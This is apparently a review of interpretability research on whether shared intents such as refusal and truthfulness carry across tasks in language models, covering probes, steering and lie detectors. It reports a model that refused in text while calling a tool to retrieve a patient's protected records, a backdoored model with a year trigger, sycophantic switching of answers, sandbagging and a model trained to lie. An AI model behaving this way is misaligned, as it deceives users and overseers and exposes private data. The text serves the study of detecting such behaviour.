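# Whether language models represent shared intent across tasks so that behavioral fixes transfer

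## What does it mean for tasks to share an intent inside a model?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, then turn it into an assistant through later stages called post-training. During post-training, the model also learns to tell the truth, refuse harmful requests and hold back when it is unsure. "Intent" here means an aim like these, whatever the task, and does not imply conscious purpose. Developers can teach an intent on only some of the tasks that users will bring. Whether it carries over to the rest depends partly on what the network has learned, which may be one computation that serves every task or a separate habit for each.

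In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a set of healthcare software tools and asked it to pull a patient's full record quietly, with no access request. The model declined in its written reply, citing patient privacy, but in the same turn it issued the command to retrieve the record, with the option for protected health information switched on. The model also refused other requests in ordinary chat but carried them out once it had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same gap between chat and tool use in six frontier models.

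The transcript has more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned refusal as a way of writing, while a separate mechanism chooses its commands. Or one refusal signal may influence both its writing and its commands, but was too weak to stop this command. Training on more examples of refusal in chat might fix the second problem but not the first. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from behavior alone, so they look at the network's internal computation.

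### Reading activations

For each piece of text, a model computes a vector at every layer. These vectors, called activations, are lists of numbers that often have thousands of entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. Part of each layer's output comes from attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another.

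Many properties of a text correspond to a direction, a line in the space of activations along which the property varies. To find one, researchers often take the average activation over examples that have the property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction d of length 1, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This sum, written d·h, is called the reading. The survey also lists properties that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, so failing to find a common direction does not rule out a common representation of some other shape.

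A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using weights learned from labeled examples. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the negative case higher.

A detector built on one task can score highly on another without having found the model's representation of danger. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a model with a hidden trigger, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. It flagged the triggered prompts with an AUROC above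 0.99, although they had used no triggered prompts to build it. They explained that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

Researchers compare two directions by computing their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 1,536 numbers per activation, they typically have cosines of around 0.03 in size, so a cosine that looks small can still be far larger than chance would produce.

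### Changing activations and weights

Steering and ablation change a model's computation, whereas reading its activations does not. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model decline harmless requests, something later in the computation depends on that direction, or at least on something the addition disturbed. Ablation subtracts an activation's component along a direction, or switches off a whole part of the network, to see which behaviors are impaired. If none are, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

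In activation patching, the experimenter records an activation while the model processes one prompt, inserts it into the run on another prompt, and checks whether the output moves toward the output for the first prompt. All these methods give evidence about causes, but they can mislead. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention may affect several properties at once or produce the expected behavior through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

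Fine-tuning, further training on a chosen set of examples, changes the network's weights, so its effects persist. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the responses they want and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more probable. Neither method specifies which internal computation should produce the better answer, so training can produce any change that gets the response right on the training tasks. This is the main reason a behavioral fix (a change, by training or intervention, meant to correct a model's conduct) may or may not transfer to other tasks.

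### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When researchers write that two tasks "share" something, they may mean that the same signal can be read in both. To test this, they train a probe on task A and score it, unchanged, on task B, or they compare the directions found for the two tasks.

People who say two tasks share an intent may also mean that the model uses the same signal to produce its behavior in both. To test this, the experimenter has to intervene, either by ablating or steering the signal and seeing whether both behaviors change, or by patching it from a run on task A into a run on task B.

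Sharing an intent may also mean that training a model on one task changes its behavior on another. Testing this requires a training experiment that keeps the second task out of the training data and includes a comparison model that did not get the fix. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small example in which models trained on written refusals sometimes also became more careful about calling tools.

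Even if researchers can read a signal of shared intent inside a model, the model may not use that signal. If it does, a fix made on one task still may not transfer to another. A small invented example illustrates both points.

### A worked example

Let s, a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The vector s stands for something present in both tasks, a for something specific to task A, and b for something specific to task B. Suppose that the researcher finds these directions:

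- task A: 0.8s + 0.6a
- task B: 0.8s + 0.6b

Each vector has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the other products are between perpendicular vectors and equal zero. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, that is about 25 standard deviations above the value expected by chance. Most people would readily and correctly call the two directions related.

Adding one unit of A's direction to the activations during task B raises B's reading by 0.64. But if the later layers produce B's behavior from b alone, the behavior doesn't change, because A's direction contains no b. The researcher's detector for B picks up s because s accompanies the behavior in the data, even though the network doesn't use s at that point. If the behavior depended on s instead, the same step would shift that input by 0.8. The cosine is 0.64 in both cases, because "cosine similarity measures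 geometry, not computation" (*Beyond Fixed Directions*, 2026).

Two tasks can also share a mechanism even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose the directions for tasks A and B have a cosine of 0, and a later layer adds the readings along them to decide whether to refuse. A step along either direction then changes refusal in both tasks. Perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) treats them that way. It studies two directions, with a cosine of 0.146, that affect whether a model relies on the text in its prompt. It tests their independence by steering along one while continuously removing the other. The steering kept its effect in three of four cases.

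Training a fix on task A may only partly fix task B, even if both tasks use s. Suppose A's behavior depends on the sum of the readings along s and a, and B's on the sum of the readings along s and b. Fixing A requires raising its sum by 1. Training can do this by raising the reading along s, which also fixes B, or the reading along a, which leaves B unchanged. If both are equally easy to shift, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps) splits the change equally between them, so B gets half the fix. In a real network, nobody knows the split in advance.

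### The same gaps in real networks

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what the model used. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in language models using "amnesic probing", which removes the information a probe has found and measures how much the model's performance suffers. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the result, a probe's accuracy need not match how much the model needs the information. Some researchers now distinguish senses of "represents" on this basis.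 *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates signals that a probe can extract from signals that change the model's actions when edited.

Whether training transfers between tasks that use the same components is less well studied, and the evidence is mixed. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) looked at pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, and estimated which components mattered causally for each. The more of these components two tasks shared, the worse the model became at the second after fine-tuning on the first. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. The overlap therefore helped predict that training on one task would affect the other, but it did not guarantee an improvement,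 which a behavioral fix requires.

Knowing where a model uses a piece of information also helps little in choosing where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing, a patching method that locates the layers a recalled fact depends on, predicts how well edits to that fact work at each layer. The tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

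More encouragingly, *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that small transformers can learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on a related task with longer examples. Ablations showed that as this ability transferred, the two tasks came to depend on more similar sets of attention heads. This did not happen with an unrelated pair of tasks. Similarity in where the heads attended was a less reliable sign of transfer, and for text-manipulation tasks it did not track transfer at all.

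### A fix that worked through shared parts

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the clearest early case of using knowledge of one task to repair another. It studied GPT2-Medium, a small model, on two tasks that look nothing alike. In the first, the prompt says that Matthew and Robert enjoyed themselves at school, then that Robert gave a ring to someone, and breaks off before the recipient's name. The model should supply "Matthew", and it ranked the right name higher every time. In the second, the prompt lists three objects with their colors, and the model has to give the color of one. It always named a color from the list, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

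They used patching to trace each task's circuit, the set of attention heads that together produce the answer. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (about 78%) served both tasks. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use the repetition to decide what to copy. The color task also used three heads that direct the copying heads to the object the question is about. The name task used four other heads. Three "inhibition heads" steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover head" directly lowers that name's probability. In the color task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over both right and wrong colors, and the negative mover head was nearly inactive.

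Merullo and his co-authors forced those four heads to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. The result is persuasive because the copying heads further along, which they had not changed directly, also paid less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from their role in the name task.

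This experiment is more a demonstration of how the model's parts connect than a usable fix. The experimenters had to specify which colors were wrong when they intervened on the heads, so the fix depended on already knowing the answers. It also involved no training, and the tasks concern an ability (picking the right word) rather than an intent such as honesty.

Later work also complicates the idea that tasks using the same heads use them for the same function. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same facts about which points in a small network had arrows between them and changed only the question, from whether a two-step path existed to whether a direct arrow did. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, that change more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and reversed the sign of its influence on another.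 When they edited an early activation in two larger models without changing the written instruction, the same heads began to respond to a different fact.

Different parts of a model can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared 75 circuits that match verbs to their subjects, taken from five models and from inputs in several frequency bands. The circuits differed in their connections, but two circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as two from the same band. Connections specific to one band also worked on the others, at 94% to 99% of the efficiency of a core common to the bands. A count of shared heads is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but a poor substitute for one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

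### Separating a task from its format

An intent shared across tasks would have to stay the same when a request looks different. A simpler question is whether a model represents a task, such as "give the opposite of this word", the same way when the format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven such relations in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each relation appeared as open questions in English, open questions in a second language, and multiple choice.

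The researchers built two kinds of vector, both by summing the outputs of a few attention heads. For a function vector, they chose the heads with the largest causal effect on the model's answer. To measure a head's effect, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the task was no longer recoverable, patched in the head's usual output, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. For a concept vector, they ignored causal effect and chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts involved the same relation, regardless of format.

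The top five heads chosen by the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open questions and multiple choice, while concept vectors grouped by relation across formats. In one steering test on Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and then gave the word "salty". The researchers added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which token's probability rose most, in percentage points.

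| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions, French | start of a French antonym (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The concept vector represents "antonym" in any format, while the function vector also encodes the format. The representation shared across formats can be read from the model, but it did not drive the answer in tests by Opiełka and colleagues. When they copied head outputs between formats, in all six combinations, the five heads with the largest effect repeatedly included heads from the function-vector set and never included any of the top concept-vector heads. Concept vectors could strengthen a task already present in the prompt, but they could not start one in a prompt without examples.

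A head's output in one format can still help the model answer in another, despite the near-perpendicular geometry. Copying a single head's output from multiple choice into English open questions raised the right answer's probability by as much as 0.23, while copying in the reverse direction raised it by at most 0.02.

Other work varies whether the prompt conveys the task through an instruction or through examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared function vectors from the two kinds of prompt and found different, partly overlapping mechanisms. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, names the task. For questions about capital cities, one such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yields "cities".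 On average, 73% of these heads were common to instruction prompts and example prompts for the same task.

In this case, the part common to both styles of prompt did affect the model's behavior. Yang and colleagues patched the heads' average outputs into prompts that didn't describe the task, and outputs from either style had similar effects. The patched outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task did not work, even when the two tasks used largely the same heads. For example, the "cities" head yields "companies" when the question is who makes a product.

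These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different changes and used different criteria to select attention heads. Opiełka's team changed the form of the question and sometimes the language, while Yang's changed only how the prompt conveyed the task. Together, the results suggest that a model can have a representation of a task that causally affects its output and persists when the prompt is reworded. They also suggest that the representation that depends least on format is not always the one that produces the answer.

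## Does a truth detector trained on one task work on another?

Truthfulness is a convenient intent to test across tasks because researchers can usually look up whether a statement is true. If a model represents truth the same way for every subject, a probe trained on sentences about cities should also separate true from false sentences about chemistry. Early results suggested that probes would transfer between subjects in this way.

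### Probes that carried over between subjects

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 short sentences on six subjects, some true ("Oranjestad is a city in Aruba") and some false. They recorded a model's activations on each sentence, trained a small neural network to label sentences from five subjects as true or false, and tested it on the sixth. Using activations from the middle layer of Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2-7B, the network averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on cities (92%) and worst on chemical elements (69%).

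Asking the model directly worked much less well. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, averaged 54% accuracy when the prompt gave it a few labeled examples, while a classifier on its activations reached 71%. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that many of these sentences were less clearly true or false than the ones they had compiled.

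In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction that would separate true sentences from false ones across different kinds of sentences. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly labeled over 95% of sentences about the meaning of Spanish words. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model.

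A probe could get such results by detecting how probable a text is, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this with a probe trained on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. It did well on the Spanish sentences, where truth and probability are strongly correlated, but worse than chance on sets where the correlation is negative. One such set has sentences beginning "The city of Paris is not in", for which the model's most probable ending is the false one, "France".

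They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They took the average difference between activations for true and false sentences about cities, including negated ones, and added it to the activations while the 13-billion-parameter model judged false sentences about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts the false sentences as confidently as true ones, the effect was 0.85. Subtracting the direction from true sentences had an effect of 0.97 toward judging them false. A logistic-regression probe trained on the same city sentences classified the Spanish ones about as well as the average difference did, but its direction produced effects of only 0.33 and 0.52.

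This is better evidence of a shared signal than any transfer score, because the model's answers on one subject changed when Marks and Tegmark added a direction found on another. However, the direction for mere probability also worked fairly well (0.70 and 0.54). They could not explain why, so some of the effect may have little to do with truth.

### The trouble with "not"

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks for a truth direction without using labels. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, their short account of the work, reports that both methods failed to generalize "in very basic ways" when run on LLaMA 30B. For example, a classifier trained on plain sentences did badly on sentences containing the word "not".

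Marks and Tegmark suggested how this can happen. A probe may detect whether the two things a sentence mentions are closely associated, as Beijing and China are, instead of whether the sentence is true. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 if the city and country it names are closely associated and −1 if they aren't. Suppose the probe's reading is pt + qc, with positive weights p and q.

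- In plain sentences, c always equals t, so the reading is (p + q)t. The probe is always right.
- In negated sentences, c is always −t, so the reading is (p − q)t. If q is larger than p, the probe is always wrong.

A truth probe trained only on plain sentences can learn a feature that matches truth on those sentences but is reversed on negated ones. If it does, adding the word "not" drops its AUROC from 1 to 0. Training on a mixture of plain and negated sentences helps separate truth from that feature, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both kinds transferred better.

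*Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) separated two directions, one that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated sentences and one that flips when the sentence contains "not". Its classifier reached 94% on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. The second result now calls for some caution, because *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that many detectors fail on new kinds of lie.

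### Seven tasks and seven directions

All these probes worked mostly on statements that a researcher had supplied. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had the models answer questions and asked whether a probe could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They used three models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini) and seven sets of questions:

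- general knowledge: NQ and SimpleQA
- general topics, with a passage to read: TriviaQA and SQuAD
- biology: BioASQ
- arithmetic: SVAMP, which is simple, and GSM8K, which has harder word problems

A language model compared each answer with a reference answer and labeled it right (y = 1) or wrong (y = −1). The researchers then took the activation vector h at the end of the answer and trained a logistic-regression probe on it. The probe's score is θ·h + b, where θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses θ and b to minimize

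average of log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first part penalizes confident mistakes. If the score is 3, it adds about 0.05 when the probe is right and about 3.05 when it is wrong. The second part penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorize its examples, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Each probe was trained on one task and scored on all seven. Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all depend on recalling facts, worked on one another's tasks. Probes transferred poorly to and from Biology and the two arithmetic tasks, and most other pairings lost a good deal of AUROC. These results are from the last layer of Qwen. Results were similar for the other models, and for a layer three-quarters of the way through each model.

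Next, they compared the probes' weights. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes had a similarity above 0.7. The more similar two probes were, the less their AUROC dropped on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. Similarity therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in the drop. Azizian and colleagues say that low similarity causes the drop, but a correlation can't establish that.

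They also trained sparse probes, replacing the penalty on squared weights with one on their absolute values. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so the remaining weights show which of the 3,584 entries in each activation a probe depends on. The sparse probes performed as well as the ordinary ones. The probes trained on TriviaQA and NQ shared over 30% of the entries they used, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15%.

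"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. Two unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.017, so even 0.3 would be far above chance, although real activations are bunched together, which makes this baseline too low. Marks and Tegmark also warned that logistic regression tilts a probe away from the truth direction to avoid interference from other features. If those features differ between tasks, the tilt will too, and two probes may look less alike than the signals they detect. The sparse probes have a similar weakness, because when several entries contain the same information, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

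### Can the other tasks supply the missing direction?

A probe trained on one task might fail on others because it mixes a shared truth signal with a task-specific one. If so, training on many tasks should help. In the previous section's example, each task's direction was 0.8 of a shared vector plus 0.6 of a private one, so any two tasks had a cosine of 0.64. Averaging six such directions keeps the shared part but shrinks the private parts, which raises the cosine with a seventh task's direction to about 0.76.

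Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, leaving out each task in turn. It always performed much worse than a probe trained on the left-out task. A more elaborate classifier, which routed each answer to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than the simple probe when trained on the same six tasks.

In their last test, they looked for the best weighted sum of the six probes from the other tasks, θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆, using labeled answers from the seventh task to choose the weights. Even with this help, the combined probe did worse than one trained on the seventh task from scratch. So no combination of the directions found on the other tasks fully captures what separates right from wrong answers on a given task.

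The tasks may still have something in common. A combined probe that falls short may still beat guessing, and the shortfall could come entirely from the part specific to each task. The paper's tests don't fully support its conclusion that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. Models could have both a general direction and several specific ones, as Zhuofan Ying and colleagues propose in their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

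The loss is still serious for anyone who wants to use such a detector. Azizian and colleagues tried to choose a cutoff that would pass no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. An ordinary cutoff passed 34% on average and far more on some tasks. Their most cautious method passed only 9%, but it also passed only 24% of right answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary cutoff.

### A probe that did carry over to question answering

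In the same month, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements, and their negations, about six topics such as animals, cities and chemical symbols. Then they applied the probes to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. The tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, for which the model wrote 20 answers to each question.

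The probes carried over to both, as well as to questions about a passage in the prompt and to summaries of news articles, where "true" means faithful to the text. The results barely changed when some of the worked examples in an MMLU prompt had wrong answers, so the probes seem to have tracked the final answer rather than the general reliability of the prompt. On sentences about animals, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in a control with random weights, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the signal must come from the model's training.

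More surprisingly, probes trained on plain statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Azizian's team had found the reverse on its tasks. One plausible reason is that the model has learned nearly all the plain facts, so the labels match what it represents as true, whereas on a hard exam it often hasn't learned the right answers.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as successful transfer. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target task. If a probe scored 0.7 on a new task and a probe trained on that task scored 0.9, the first paper would count the transfer as a success and the second would count it as a failure.

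A practical test by Bao's team gives a better idea of how well the probe transferred. Of the answers that Llama wrote for TriviaQA, 55.3% were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore kept about 93% of the right answers, but it also let through about 65% of the wrong ones. Filtering answers this way is useful on average, but it can't be relied on to catch any particular mistake.

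In the same paper, Bao and colleagues also tested negation and attributed failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, again counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. In the stronger models, the choice of probe made little difference.

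### Which layer the probe reads

The result of each of these comparisons depends on which layer of the network the researchers examined. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

On simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both simple and negated sentences. A researcher who tested only simple facts would therefore have no reason to choose a probe from layer 20 over one from layer 6, which fails on negation.

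To see what changed, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false sentences lay along each of Bürger's two directions:

| Layer | Direction that flips with "not" | Direction that tracks truth either way |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the other direction. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, where the two are equal, so their pair of directions looks like a stage in the computation rather than a permanent feature of how the model represents truth. Bao's team also took activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the negation failures they attributed to the weaker models might have disappeared a few layers later.

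The choice of layer doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues used late layers, well past those where negation causes problems, and still found biology and arithmetic isolated. Poulis and colleagues found other limits by making the statements harder in steps. Probes for simple facts worked well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but mostly failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on a two-city version of the counting task scored only 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction.

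Even a probe trained on equations with three operations did poorly on them. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the equation, in which case no detector could transfer to the task. Low transfer to a hard task is therefore weak evidence about how a model represents truth, unless a probe trained on that task does well. The harder statements were also longer, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

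Probes trained on arithmetic sometimes work on facts, too. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation scored 0.96 on average across the three simple factual tasks. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the score rose to 1.0. Adding the question also changed the directions the probes found. For simple facts, probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular to those trained without it, while probes trained with different wordings of the question stayed closely aligned. A direction found while a model processes a statement may therefore be a poor guide to the one it forms when it has to judge the statement. This may be another reason why studies of statements and studies of answers disagree.

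### What a near-perfect score can hide

A probe can also transfer almost perfectly for the wrong reason. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two copies of each of five models and fine-tuned one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Both copies were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network. Zolfaghari then trained a probe to distinguish the activations of the "honest" copy from those of the "dishonest" one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zolfaghari stresses that these labels are loose, because the experiment doesn't establish that the "dishonest" copy still represents the right answer.

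The probe transferred to MMLU with a score of 0.99 or more in four of the five models. As a control, Zolfaghari then trained two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell those copies apart just as well.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Reworded TruthfulQA | Copies trained on unrelated data (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58–0.59 | 1.00 |
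| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three runs) | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54–0.56 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations whatever the training data contain. The original probe may have learned to tell the copies apart by this trace, which would be just as easy to detect on MMLU as on TruthfulQA. Zolfaghari argues that the trace and the honesty signal are largely separate, since the direction that distinguishes the unrelated copies has an average cosine of less than 0.05 with the honesty direction. But each pair of copies may differ along its own direction, so a low cosine with one pair's trace doesn't show that the honesty direction is free of its own pair's trace.

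The scores on reworded questions are hard to reconcile with a general representation of dishonesty. Replacing some words, changing the sentence structure or translating a question into another language and back lowered the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59. It would be odd for a detector of dishonesty to work on a college physics exam but fail on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, the set that supplied its training questions. However, Zolfaghari lost the original computing setup, and the add-ons in the rewording experiment may have had different training settings from those in the main one. The drop could therefore come partly from a change of models, which would be expected to lower the score if the probe had learned to recognize a particular pair of copies.

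Steering along the direction was inconclusive. The share of wrong answers rose and fell without a consistent pattern, and the models often repeated the same words at the strengths Zolfaghari tried. A more direct test would be to train the probe on one pair of honest and dishonest copies and score it on another pair made the same way from a different random start.

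## Can general and task-specific truth directions exist in the same model?

A truth probe can fail on a new task even when the model has a signal common to both tasks, because several directions may separate true from false equally well in the training data and the probe may not learn the shared one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in a few and some that work in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain finds a blend of them. If so, a model may still have narrow directions when a probe works in other domains, and a probe's failure there is only weak evidence that the model lacks a general one.

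### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

To test the idea, Ying and his co-authors assembled statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

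The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each other kind, half of them true. Some of the false statements contain "not" and others have a wrong number or name, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation.

They also built a dataset of sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favored a particular option. If the user favored a different option and the model switched to it, they counted the new answer as a lie. The model switched 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, except that the user favors the model's original answer.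 The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement. Calling the switch a lie assumes that the model still represents its first answer as true after hearing from an apparent expert.

In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt includes the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user has asked for false statements, so true statements count as lies here. The collection also includes three existing deception tests, which cover insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

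The main probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 33, averaged over the response.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
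| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

Probes for each of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on some of the deception tests. Probes from earlier papers also failed on the two unusual kinds of lie. The results may slightly overstate transfer among the five, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among those same five. Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer can determine whether a truth probe transfers at all.

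The score of 0.28 is more informative than 0.5 would be, because reversing the probe would give 0.72. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such reversals can arise. Models played a game in which they were supposed to tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to every rival. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on the rival trials, but a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was still readable, but the prompt had stated it, so the second probe may have found a stored copy of the prompt.

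Labels coincide in the same way in the expectation-inverted dataset, where every "honest" statement is false. A probe trained only on this dataset can succeed by detecting falsehood, but a pure falsehood detector would score close to 0 on ordinary statements. The actual score of 0.28 suggests that the probe picked up falsehood mixed with something else.

### What joint training can and cannot show

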